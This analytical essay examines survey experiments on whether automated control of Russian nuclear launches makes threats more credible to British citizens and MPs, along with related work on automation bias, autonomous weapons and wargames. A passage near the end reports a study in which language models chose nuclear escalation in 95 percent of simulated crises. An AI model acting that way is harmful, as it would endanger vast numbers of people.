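Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, respondents could check the answer themselves. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds that included AI advice, whether right or wrong, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. Among only the easier rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for age,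 sex and background in AI.

Military training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent, so they probably had less need for advice. They were also all at an American academy and took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common.

Cadets and civilians showed almost identical algorithm aversion, rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4 percent and 45.1 percent of rounds respectively. Kahn and colleagues say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer, but the published counts are close to the number of rounds expected with AI advice of any kind. If 702 civilians played five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four out of every nine, there would be about 1,560 such rounds, and the published count is 1,592.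 The same calculation for the cadets gives 524, and the published count is 516. The analysis therefore appears to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the respondent. If so, people who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept their answer were counted as rejecting good advice, and the true rate of distrust could be far lower. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people who keep their first answer may simply be confident in it.

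An experiment in an undergraduate thesis came closer to the nuclear setting. Its 113 participants worked through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, with less than two minutes for each. They saw 25 early-warning indicators and decided whether to strike first. In the last crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but an AI system put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended an attack. Among participants whose AI had performed sensibly in the earlier crises, 31.4 percent attacked, compared with 8.8 percent of those without AI and 9.1 percent of those whose AI had made an obvious mistake earlier.

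These percentages correspond to about 11 people out of 35, 3 out of 34 and 4 out of 44, so their exact values mean little. The experiment also had no group with a human adviser, and participants might have deferred just as readily to a confident general. Still, it is a useful warning about how quickly people come to trust a system that has worked a few times, and it suggests that one visible failure can undo that trust.

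In all three experiments, people judged a machine that was on their own side and that they could ignore. Their answers provide some evidence about whether a human would catch a computer's mistake, but they do not measure how frightening an enemy's computer would be.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Autonomous weapons are closer to an automated nuclear threat, because a machine decides whom to kill. For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 Americans in June 2022 to imagine that the United States was taking part in a UN-backed operation against insurgents in Nigeria. A commander could attack a suspected training camp with either a remotely piloted drone or one that picked its own target. Without information about error rates, only 7 percent preferred the autonomous drone.

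Other groups learned what earlier operations had shown about each drone's risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. When the risk was the same for both drones, the odds of choosing the autonomous one doubled. When the piloted drone was modestly more error-prone, those odds rose about another tenfold. Converted roughly to percentages, support went from 7 percent to 13 percent and then to around 60 percent. Support rose little further when the piloted drone was much more error-prone, so a sizeable minority did not want the autonomous drone even if it would kill fewer civilians.

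In a separate survey, Rosendorf and colleagues asked 300 Americans to estimate the risk themselves instead of giving them a figure. The average estimate of the chance of misidentifying a target was about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. This 18-point gap is the nearest thing to an outside check on the 13-point gap in the British study. The two studies differed in country, weapon and kind of mistake, and the drones belonged to the respondents' own side, but people again expected more mistakes from the machine. This makes it less likely that the British result came only from the wording of the trigger or from a low opinion of Russian engineers.

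Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka later joined Anja Dahlmann for a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about the risk of mistakes changed opinion in much the same way in all four countries, although Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall. It made no significant difference whether the weapon was used against a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The experiment did not vary who owned the weapon.

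In January 2026, a larger survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including Britain, China and the United States, about three lethal and three non-lethal uses of military AI. Within each set, the AI either supported a human decision, acted with a human in the loop, or acted alone. Support fell as automation increased and was lower for lethal uses, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. The survey measured support for using AI, which mostly concerns what one's own side should do, and did not ask how often people expected the systems to go wrong.

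Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw AI as risky to be less supportive of military AI, but they were more supportive. The researchers suggest strategic necessity as an explanation, since a dangerous technology may seem like something one's own country cannot do without. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive. These are correlations, but they suggest another way a frightening Russian launch computer could backfire on Moscow, by leading Britons who feared it to want more military AI of their own.

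### From one's own machine to an enemy's

Respondents in the drone and aircraft experiments were deciding whether to trust a machine operating on their behalf. Their answers are therefore more useful for guessing how Russians would treat a Russian launch system than how British people would view it.

These results suggest that an automated launch system would be unpopular at home. Schwartz and Horowitz say that fear of losing control may reduce public support for adopting one, but their respondents were judging another country's system. The finding that only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone is better evidence, though those respondents were Americans, and Putin doesn't have to worry about polls as much as an American president does.

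A leader who keeps the final decision still learns about incoming missiles from computers. If his officers defer to a false warning as readily as some participants in the thesis's advice experiments did, a human-controlled arsenal also carries a risk from automation. Respondents who pictured Putin calmly weighing the evidence may have underestimated the risk of an accident under human control, in which case the real gap in accident risk between the two threats is smaller than the 13 points they perceived. The West Point results suggest that trained officers would do better than civilians, but identifying a picture of an aircraft in ten seconds is very different from judging whether Moscow is about to be destroyed.

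The expectation that machines will make mistakes does carry over to an enemy's machine. A launch computer can fire when it should not, or fail to fire when it should. Credibility and perceived accident risk were both higher for the automated threat than for Putin's, so on average people seem to have imagined a machine that was too ready to fire rather than one that was broken. Someone who thought that Russian software was simply useless would expect both kinds of mistake, and so might find the automated threat less believable.

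A state that wants leverage from an automated launch system needs the target to believe that the computer will certainly fire if NATO strikes and almost certainly not fire otherwise. The drone experiment suggests that beliefs about accuracy are easy to change, since a modest difference in error rates was enough to sway a majority. Russia could try something similar by publishing test results. But Rosendorf and colleagues gave respondents figures from past operations, which there was no particular reason to doubt. No automated launch system has a record in war, and few people in Britain would trust Moscow's account of how well one had done in tests. The system could only build up a record of years without a launch, and a system that was broken, switched off or imaginary would have the same record.

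None of these experiments varied which country owned the machine, so the 13 points combine what Britons think of launch computers with what they think of Russian ones. To try to separate the two, researchers could describe the same automated system to everyone but randomly vary whether it belongs to Russia, the United States or Britain, with a human-controlled version of each for comparison. If automation added 13 points in all three cases, the fear would be about computers. If it added 13 for Russia and 3 for Britain, the fear would be mostly about Russia, and a more trusted country might be able to automate a threat without losing as much leverage.

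## How Members of Parliament judged the two threats

Study 3 presented the scenario to 117 sitting MPs in October 2024, using the softer wording of Study 2. The MPs thought a nuclear strike was about equally likely whether Putin or a computer controlled the launch, and they saw little difference in the risk of an accident. But fewer supported crossing the red line when the computer was in control.

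Schwartz and Horowitz give the averages in their preprint:

| | Ambiguous | Human-controlled | Automated | Change from human-controlled to automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% | +0.56 points, not significant |
| Perceived accident risk | none given | 26.3% | 28.2% | +1.61 points, not significant |
| Opposition to crossing the red line, seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | +0.18, p ≈ .04 |

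The last column compares each MP's own answers to the two threats. It doesn't exactly match the gaps between the averages, probably because some MPs skipped a question. When Schwartz and Horowitz reduced the seven-point scale to yes or no, support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower under the automated threat (p ≈ .02).

If the scale runs from 1 for strong support to 7 for strong opposition, the average MP was below the midpoint of 4 and so leaned towards striking Russian forces, even after reading about the computer-controlled nuclear threat.

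Compared with the ambiguous threat, the human-controlled nuclear threat raised MPs' estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 3.62 points and their opposition to the strike by 0.39 points on the scale. The automated nuclear threat raised them by 4.45 and 0.56 points, respectively. All four increases were statistically significant, though Schwartz and Horowitz call them "quite moderate" and smaller than the changes among citizens.

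A few weeks after the survey, Prime Minister Keir Starmer said of Russia's nuclear rhetoric, "that's not going to deter our support for Ukraine". Schwartz and Horowitz think their results contradict this, but the contradiction is weak. Starmer was talking about helping Ukraine, not bombing Russian troops, and the average MP still favoured the strike despite a shift of half a point.

### What 117 MPs can reveal

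A survey this small could easily miss a modest effect. For paired answers, the standard error is:

standard error = s/√n

Here n is the number of MPs and s is the standard deviation of the change in each MP's answer from one threat to the other. Schwartz and Horowitz do not give s in their table, but their significance levels narrow it down. The rises of 3.62 and 4.45 points each had a p-value between .01 and .05, which implies that s was somewhere between 15 and 30 points for those comparisons. If it was similar for the comparison between Putin and the computer, the results look like this:

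| Assumed s | Standard error | 95 percent confidence interval for the credibility effect | Smallest effect with an 80 percent chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 1.4 | −2 to 3 | 4 points |
| 20 points | 1.8 | −3 to 4 | 5 points |
| 30 points | 2.8 | −5 to 6 | 8 points |

Automation could have raised MPs' belief in the threat by two or three points without the survey detecting it. But their answers, even in the bottom row, are very hard to reconcile with a rise as large as the citizens' 12.3 points. Jordan and colleagues found that asking people repeatedly tends to shrink effects by about a fifth, but correcting for that would only raise the upper limit from about 6 points to 8. The same reasoning applies to perceived accident risk, which rose by over 13 points among citizens.

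MPs do seem to have reacted less than citizens, at least on these two questions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may understand nuclear deterrence better and have more faith in it, though they add that the average MP is "far from a nuclear expert". On accidents, they suggest that MPs may trust a country to test such a system before using it. That trust would be optimistic in Russia's case. The explanation also fits poorly with the computer's broader trigger, which testing would not fix.

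*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* offers another reading, that the credibility result shows how hard it may be to convince a government that an automated system exists. In the first formula, the gain from automation is q × (a − h), which is close to zero if MPs doubted that the system was on or thought the computer hardly more likely to launch than Putin. The intelligence confirmation in the scenario makes the first possibility less likely, although politicians may not treat it as conclusive. The second is at least as plausible. Study 2's wording does not specify that the computer has the final decision, so an MP could assume that Putin would find a way to stop it.

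### How solid the nine-point drop is

The result depends on very few people, because nine percent of 117 MPs is about 11. Suppose that 17 MPs supported the strike under Putin's threat but not under the computer's, and six did the reverse. These invented numbers give a drop of about nine points and a p-value of about .02 on a simple test. If three of the 17 had supported the strike under both threats, the p-value would be about .07.

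It was also one of three comparisons between the two threats. If automation had no effect and the three tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 14 percent. But Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted the direction, and Study 1 had already found greater opposition among citizens.

Schwartz and Horowitz write in the preprint's table that the p-values indicate whether differences are "statistically greater than 0", which could mean that they used a one-sided test. Such a test counts only differences in the predicted direction, so its p-value is half the usual one. The p-value for the nine-point result rose from about .01 in the preprint to about .02 in the article, as would be expected if they had switched to a two-sided test. Rounding or a small change in the analysis could also explain the rise. If the preprint's tests were one-sided, a two-sided test would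 raise the p-value for the seven-point scale, the more detailed measure, from about .04 to about .08, and the effect would no longer be significant.

The choice of a yes-or-no measure also affects how much of the difference in support automation seems to explain. On that measure, support was 13.3 points lower after the automated threat than after the ambiguous one. The comparison with Putin accounts for about nine of those points, so automation seems to explain two-thirds of the difference. On the seven-point scale, it seems to explain only a third (0.18 out of 0.56), even though both measures use the same answers from the same MPs.

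This can happen because the yes-or-no version counts only moves across a single line. An MP who goes from slight support to neutral counts fully, while one who goes from strong to slight support does not count at all. The yes-or-no version is defensible because votes in Parliament are yes or no. But Schwartz and Horowitz used the full scale to test the effect on citizens, so the full scale is the better basis for comparing the two groups. The yes-or-no result is also easy to overstate. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz write that MPs were nine points more likely to "support backing down", but some of those MPs may only have become undecided.

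Seeing both threats could also have influenced the answers, since some MPs may have felt that the more alarming version deserved a different answer. But an MP who wanted to please the researchers would surely also have said that the computer was more likely to launch and more likely to malfunction. Answers to those questions did not shift, which counts against this explanation but does not rule out that seeing one threat affected answers about the other.

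Automation probably made MPs somewhat more cautious, but the effect on the full scale is small, and nine points may well be an overestimate.

### Why MPs might back down without believing the threat more

The theory holds that automation works by making people expect a launch, but it did not noticeably do so here. By the leverage formula, MPs also had no extra reason to hold back under the automated threat. If accident risk stands in for C, D − C calculated from the averages is 12.2 points for the human-controlled threat and 10.9 for the automated one, so holding back would reduce the danger slightly less under the automated threat.

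Imprecise measurement may explain part of the puzzle. When Putin moved from a vague warning to an open nuclear threat, MPs' belief rose by 3.62 points and their opposition by 0.39. At that rate, a rise in belief of only 1.7 points would increase opposition by 0.18, and the survey could easily have missed a rise that small. This calculation probably overstates how much belief affects opposition, because the open threat also named Britain as a target, which could have increased opposition without changing anyone's estimate of the odds.

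Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations of their own. The first is that MPs gave similar best estimates for both threats but were less sure of their estimate for the computer, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with it. They compare this to Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that someone who doubts that God exists should believe anyway, since they would lose little by wrongly believing but could face eternal damnation for wrongly disbelieving. Backing down over Estonia would likewise do finite harm, while the harm from nuclear war is potentially infinite.

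If nuclear war were infinitely bad, as the comparison with Pascal's argument assumes, a 38.5 percent chance of it would be as unacceptable as a 39.1 percent chance, and MPs should have backed down from Putin as well. Pascal's argument is also weaker when both choices carry a risk of nuclear war, and MPs put the chance of an accidental launch at more than a quarter even if NATO respected the red line.

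Suppose one MP is confident that the chance of nuclear use is 39 percent, and another thinks it is equally likely to be 9 percent or 69 percent. Both have a best estimate of 39 percent, so someone who weighed only the expected loss would treat the two cases alike. But many people dislike not knowing the odds and give extra weight to the worst case, which economists call ambiguity aversion. If the second MP gives the worst case of 69 percent a weight of one-fifth and the average of 39 percent a weight of four-fifths, she will act as if the chance were 45 percent.

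But the same caution applies to accidents. An MP who is unsure what a Russian computer would do after a NATO strike is presumably also unsure what it would do if NATO did not strike. If focusing on the worst case raises C as much as D, it gives her no more reason to back down.

Schwartz and Horowitz's point that nobody can bargain with a computer may matter more for how bad an MP expects the war to be than for how likely she thinks nuclear use is. The credibility question was about the use of "at least one" nuclear weapon, so she would give the same answer whether she expected one explosion or a hundred. She might think that Putin would fire once and then negotiate, while a computer would keep firing as long as NATO kept striking. In the second formula, this belief increases L, the loss from nuclear use, without changing D or C. An increase of about 12 percent in L would offset the small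 fall in D − C, and a larger increase would favour backing down.

Schwartz and Horowitz's second explanation is the political excuse mentioned earlier, that a government can blame the unprecedented computer when it backs down. They draw on a 2012 study by Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky of leaders who back down after receiving new information. In the formula, a good excuse lowers V, the value of intervening, because part of that value is avoiding the embarrassment of breaking a promise.

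This explanation fits the figures rather well, since it doesn't require MPs to have changed their beliefs about Russia. Voters might accept the excuse, because British citizens found the automated threat more believable. However, citizens in Study 1 also became more opposed to the strike, and the excuse would not explain their shift because they have no voters to answer to. Fear of a war that nobody could stop would explain the opposition in both groups.

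Future surveys could ask MPs for the lowest and highest chance of nuclear use they consider plausible for each threat, along with their best estimate. If the range widened under automation, and the MPs whose ranges widened most were the ones who stopped supporting the strike, uncertainty would be the likely reason. If the ranges stayed the same, that explanation would be doubtful. The question is especially worth asking because uncertainty is the only explanation that Schwartz and Horowitz repeat in their 2026 article.

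The other explanations are harder to separate. To test whether MPs imagined a worse war, researchers could ask them how many weapons Russia would probably use. To test the political excuse, they could tell half the MPs that the government will keep the automation secret from the public. Voters would then never hear the excuse, so if this explanation is right, the effect of the computer should disappear in that half. But only about 20 MPs changed their minds in either direction, so any of these tests would need a larger sample or several surveys.

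### Do politicians answer as citizens do?

Schwartz and Horowitz had some reason to expect MPs to react like the public. In 2022, Joshua Kertzer reviewed 162 cases in which researchers had run the same experiment on ordinary people and on elites, such as politicians, officials and military officers. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise it, the effects did not differ in direction between the two groups in over 98 percent of cases, or in size in almost 90 percent.

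Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, reanalysed the data. They removed cases they considered unsuitable, such as placebo tests and non-political questions, and combined similar treatments. The general finding held, but they found that most of the treatments had no significant effect on either politicians or citizens. If an experiment affects neither group, the two will seem to agree.

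Only 28 treatments had a significant effect on the public, and in 12 of those, or 43 percent, the effect on elites was significantly different. Among the 30 treatments that had a significant effect on elites, the two groups differed in 19, or 63 percent. These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement, because significant effects in small samples tend to be overestimates. Guntermann and Lenz warn against reading much into so few cases. Even so, the figures weaken Kertzer's review as evidence that an effect found among citizens will also appear among politicians.

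Automation clearly changed how credible citizens found the threat, so a gap between citizens and MPs on credibility should not be very surprising. The gap is large, at roughly 12 points. Schwartz and Horowitz caution that the groups are hard to compare directly because the study designs differed, but this is unlikely to account for most of the gap.

Studies of nuclear weapons have found sizeable gaps between elites and the public. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, surveyed British citizens and parliamentarians about a hypothetical conflict and found the parliamentarians significantly more averse to using nuclear or chemical weapons. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, compared the American public with US military officers and strategists and found the same pattern. Members of the public who knew more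 about nuclear weapons, or considered the subject more important, answered more like the officers.

These findings concern how much people support using nuclear weapons, while Study 3 measures how much a change in a Russian threat alters people's answers. Politicians could oppose nuclear use much more than voters do and still react the same way to a launch computer. The studies behind these findings also asked about carrying out strikes, and a person's willingness to use a nuclear weapon may have little to do with whether she believes an enemy will use one.

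If MPs were less impressed by the computer because they knew more, as Logan's explanation implies, well-informed citizens should also have reacted less than other citizens. Study 1 found no consistent pattern like this, but its test was too weak to be conclusive. Schwartz and Horowitz also found "little consistent evidence" that the effects varied between different kinds of MPs, but their sample, with only about 21 Conservatives, was too small to detect much variation.

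### Whether citizens' views reach leaders

The citizens' answers matter more if politicians listen to them. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* summarises a 2025 experiment that tested this on 103 British parliamentarians, 406 British government employees and 420 American ones. The government employees worked in policy roles, but the researchers recruited them through Prolific, so few were likely to be involved in nuclear decisions.

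Respondents imagined that they were national security advisers to the prime minister or president. In one scenario, Iran had killed thousands of people with missiles and chemical weapons, and the government was choosing between a nuclear and a conventional response. Respondents were randomly assigned to read either that a poll found about four-fifths of the British or American public supported a nuclear response, or that about four-fifths opposed one. In another scenario, respondents judged whether India would retaliate after a Pakistani nuclear attack, and the poll was of Indian citizens.

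In the table, the first figure in each pair is for respondents who read that the public was opposed, and the second is for those who read that it was in favour.

| | British parliamentarians | British officials | American officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to advise a nuclear strike on Iran | 19% → 35% | 26% → 42% | 34% → 57% |
| Think their own leader likely to prefer one | 23% → 36% | 37% → 59% | 48% → 67% |
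| Think India's leader likely to prefer nuclear retaliation | 64% → 77% | 58% → 83% | 61% → 82% |

Every figure rose with public support. All the differences among officials were significant, but only the Indian result was significant among parliamentarians. The 16-point difference in parliamentarians' advice on Iran narrowly missed significance (p = .054), which shows how little a comparison between two groups of about 50 politicians can establish. The difference in their beliefs about what the prime minister would do was much further from significance (p = .377).

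Results were weaker in a third scenario, in which North Korea had attacked with nuclear weapons and the question was whether to reply in kind. Public support again raised the share who would advise a nuclear strike, by 9 to 11 points, but the effect was significant only for British officials, not for American officials or British parliamentarians. Public opinion may count for less when an enemy has already used nuclear weapons or can strike back. Russia can also strike back, so voters' influence in a crisis over Estonia might be closer to the North Korean case than to the Iranian one.

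Parliamentarians' willingness to advise a nuclear strike on Iran rose by 16 points when polled public support for one went from at most 19 percent to 81 percent, a swing of at least 62 points. In Study 1, automation reduced citizens' support for striking Russian forces by five points. If parliamentarians responded proportionally, a swing of that size would change their willingness by little more than one point. Public opinion can probably influence a nuclear decision, but this change looks too small to have much influence on Parliament.

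The Indian scenario is instead about whether the public in the country making a threat affects how believable the threat is. *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics* (Seitz, 2026) describes another survey experiment that found such an effect, particularly for democracies. Respondents also gave considerable weight to the leader's psychology and ideology. Russian public opinion would therefore probably matter less than Indian opinion to a British MP judging a nuclear threat, and Putin's character would matter more. With an automated system, both would matter mainly for judging whether Putin would switch it on and leave it running.

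## What the results can and cannot show about real crises

Respondents in all three studies read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that Russia's launch system was switched on. A real government would at first have only Russia's claim. The experiments therefore measure how people react when they have good reason to believe the automated system is on, and an unconfirmed announcement might have a much weaker effect.

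The mixing formula gives a rough estimate of how much a government's doubt would shrink the effect. Automation raised credibility by 12.3 points in Study 1. If a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the system is on, the effect falls to 0.3 × 12.3, or about 3.7 points. This assumes that respondents in Study 1 were certain the system was on. If they were only 80 percent sure on average, certainty would have raised credibility by about 15.4 points, and a 30 percent belief would raise it by about 4.6.

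Doubt should reduce the fear of accidents in the same proportion, from about 13 points to about 4. The change in leverage, D − C, was close to zero when the agencies vouched for the system, and it stays close to zero without their assurance or anyone else's.

In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz write that their results suggest a "reasonable non-zero probability" of automation might make a state think harder about backing down. The experiments did not test this, because nobody read a version in which the system's existence was in doubt, but it could still be true. If MPs became more cautious because they were unsure what a computer would do, an unconfirmed claim would add to that uncertainty, and its effect on their willingness to strike might shrink by less than the formula implies.

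### Would anyone believe the announcement?

If automated threats work, a state can try to get the same benefit by lying, without the risk that a computer starts a war. Schwartz and Horowitz raise this problem themselves. To see how much it matters, suppose that every state that automates its launch decision says so, since a secret system deters nobody. The target's belief in the claim should then be:

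q = r / (r + (1 − r)·b)

- q is the chance, in the target's view, that the claim is true.
- r is the chance, before any announcement, that a state in this position would really automate.
- b is the chance that a state that has not automated would claim that it had.

The table uses an invented r of 10 percent and multiplies q by the 12.3 points from Study 1.

| Chance that a non-automated state would bluff (b) | Belief in the claim (q) | Effect on credibility |
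|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 8.5 points |
| 25% | 31% | 3.8 points |
| 100% | 10% | 1.2 points |

In the bottom row, every state would make the claim, so the target learns nothing from it. To be believed, a state has to do something that a bluffer would be unwilling or unable to do.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could try to convince others that its launch system is automated through a test or demonstration, a public statement, or a private message to the target government. A demonstration could show that a computer can launch a missile, but outsiders could not tell whether an officer had been standing by to stop it. A public statement puts the leader's reputation at stake, and Schwartz and Horowitz cite evidence that this matters to some extent even in autocracies. But a leader loses his reputation for honesty only if someone catches him lying, and nobody can easily check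 whether the system is automated until NATO strikes. If no missile follows, he can say that he switched the system off to prevent a nuclear war.

Espionage is more promising, because the bluffer doesn't control what spies and intercepted messages reveal. In the middle row, q is 31 percent. If British intelligence would find evidence of a real system 60 percent of the time, and would wrongly find evidence of an imaginary one 10 percent of the time, then finding evidence would raise q to about 73 percent and the effect on credibility to about 9 points. Finding nothing would lower q to about 16 percent and the effect to 2 points.

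Real intelligence agencies may be wrong more often than the 10 percent error rate assumes. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead. A state that is bluffing could also plant evidence for foreign agencies to find.

The other arguments that Schwartz and Horowitz offer in August 2026 concern r. Recent progress in AI makes it easy to believe that a state has the technology. A leader who is losing a war, or an autocrat known to distrust his own army, may seem desperate enough to use it. These considerations could matter a lot, because raising r from 10 to 30 percent, with the same 25 percent chance of a bluff, would raise q to 63 percent.

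### Would a leader ever hand over the decision?

AI Frontiers argues that r is practically zero everywhere, partly because opponents could manipulate the data that a launch system relies on, there are no nuclear wars to train it on, and American law calls for a human in the loop. Its main argument is that politicians are confident in their own judgment and would never give up the most important decision of their lives. It argues that an elected leader who proposed doing so would soon lose office, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to let anyone or anything else decide. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch. AI Frontiers also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

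Perimeter fits this argument fairly well, although it might look like a counterexample. The Soviet leaders gave up control only for a situation in which they would already be dead.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, partly agrees with the argument, noting that leaders try to avoid tying their hands in a conflict and that militaries want full control over weapons of mass destruction. But he makes an exception for Russia, which has worked on Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, though how far the project has got is disputed. He also argues that autocrats may like machines because soldiers can turn against their rulers.

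An autocrat who fears that his soldiers will disobey him has a good reason to automate the officers' job of carrying out a launch order, but a poor reason to automate his own decision to give one. He wants his orders carried out, and a computer that makes that decision could launch without one.

In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz accepted that most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use. They wrote that a leader might do so if he feared that a first strike would kill him before he could respond, if he feared losing a fast conventional war before he had time to think, or if he was already losing and wanted to gamble. The last two situations could apply to a Russian leader whose army in Estonia expects NATO forces to arrive.

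AI Frontiers claims that leaders would never hand control of a nuclear launch to a computer. This is probably true of nearly all leaders nearly all of the time, but "never" is hard to defend because the exceptions would be desperate leaders with few other options. Even if the claim is slightly wrong, it weakens an automated threat, because officials in London can also doubt that a leader would give up control. British MPs know from experience that politicians dislike giving up control, which may be one reason why automating the threat did not raise their estimate of the chance of a launch.

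### Other countries and other kinds of threat

All three studies used Russia as the coercer. Its history with Perimeter probably makes its claim easier to believe than most countries' would be, so q might be lower elsewhere. But automation would raise the perceived chance of a launch by more if the leader were more restrained than Putin. If people put the chance of a launch by the leader at 20 percent instead of 50, and by the computer at 80 percent, automation they were sure existed would add 60 points instead of 30. However, people would also find it harder to believe that such a leader had built the machine. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Horowitz expects the temptation to automate to be strongest for states that doubt their forces would survive an attack, such as North Korea or even Pakistan.

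The target was a nuclear power. A human-controlled threat is easier to believe when the target cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons, so automation should add less credibility in that case.

Estonia also had a promise of defence from NATO. Without that promise, more Britons would presumably oppose the strike whoever controlled the weapons. The effect of automation on their willingness to defy Russia could then be larger or smaller, depending on how many people were close to changing their minds. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a coercer's claim to have automated control of its weapons would be less believable if the coercer cared little about what was at stake, especially in an offensive campaign.

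The experiments tested only an offensive threat made during a crisis. Automation might add more credibility to a defensive threat when an attack could kill the leaders who would order retaliation. If everyone is 95 percent sure that a living leader would answer a nuclear attack, a computer can add at most five percentage points. But if the attack has an even chance of killing everyone who could give the order, the chance of retaliation drops to 47.5 percent, and a computer that is 95 percent reliable would raise it back to 95 percent. Perimeter served this purpose, but no respondent in these studies judged a threat of this kind.

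Schwartz and Horowitz also propose studying long-term threats to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack or a major cyberattack. Few people would expect a sane leader to carry out such a threat, so automating it could make it much more credible. However, the system would have to stay on for years, and it is easy to imagine it misreading a cyberattack.

### Answering alone, with nothing at stake

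The respondents made their judgments without advisers, and their answers could not affect Estonia's safety. Real danger would probably make both automated and human-controlled threats more frightening, but it is unknown whether it would widen or narrow the gap between them.

The effects of time pressure are also hard to predict. Horowitz cites Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgment and slower, deliberate thought, and notes that speed pushes people towards quick judgment. According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response, but hypersonic weapons can reduce this to under 10 minutes. Leaders in a hurry also tend to stick with the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first few days but later dropped them.

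Leaders would have 15 to 30 minutes to respond to incoming missiles, but NATO would probably have days to decide whether to strike Russian forces in Estonia. A survey that gives people time to think is therefore more realistic than it first seems, although decisions would become rushed if the computer fired.

Leaders in a real crisis would also receive far more information than the survey respondents did. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information while speeding up escalation. Respondents read one clear sentence about who controlled the launch, whereas a minister might read it among fifty reports, several of which contradicted it. The extra information would probably weaken the effect of automation, unless the computer's role was alarming enough to dominate discussion.

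Advisers would also look for a way around the trigger. A computer that watches for missiles and strike aircraft may not react to ground troops. Putin could still order a launch in response to those troops, but that threat would be human-controlled. The effectiveness question asked only about crossing the red line, so the answers may overstate how much the machine would restrict a government whose advisers can find such a workaround. Studies 1 and 2 also asked about other military action, and Schwartz and Horowitz could use those answers to compare the automated and human-controlled threats directly.

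### Opinions from 2023 and 2024

AI has improved a great deal since the last of the three surveys, and people have seen more of it in war. According to AI Frontiers, all sides used AI in the 2026 war with Iran, in which American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. AI Frontiers also describes the publicity around a King's College London study in which language models "reached for the nuclear trigger" in 95 percent of simulated crises. Britons who have read that headline may find it easier to believe in a computer that controls nuclear launches than respondents did in 2023.

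A separate question is whether people now trust such a system more. Horowitz describes a common pattern in which people first trust a new technology too much, then too little, and finally learn roughly what it can do. He presents this as a simplified model, and we can't use it to tell which stage the British public has reached.

The coercer would gain most if people came to think that military AI was both very capable and very reliable. Credibility would stay high while perceived accident risk fell, so D − C would grow. If people came to think of AI as powerful but erratic, credibility and perceived accident risk would both rise, and leverage might not change.

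Nuclear threats may also shock people less than they once did. Sukin and Seitz, in their article on domestic politics and nuclear deterrence, note that media accounts suggest nuclear bluster is more common than ever. A public that has heard many threats and seen no launches might discount the next one, although an automated threat would at least be a new kind.

Researchers could settle much of this cheaply by repeating Study 1 word for word with 800 new people. They would have a good chance of detecting a rise in the true effect from 12 points to 20, but a rise of two or three points would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

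### What a wargame adds and loses

Wargames deal with some of these problems by making people argue about a crisis for several hours. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a wargame between 2018 and 2020 with 580 players in 115 teams. About 71 percent of the players were American, 56 percent had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 16 percent had some expertise in nuclear weapons.

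Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power, with roles such as head of state and defence minister. In the first scenario, an equally strong nuclear neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and declared that it now ruled the region. In the second, the neighbour invaded and readied its nuclear forces. Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned teams to have a way to hack the neighbour's nuclear command system, a weakness in their own system, both, or neither. The teams then wrote a response plan and chose from 16 possible actions.

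No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 percent did in the second. The rate was 21 percent among teams that could hack the neighbour and had no weakness of their own, 11 percent among teams that could hack but had a weakness, and zero among teams that could not hack. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in the hacking tool was more dangerous than fear of being hacked.

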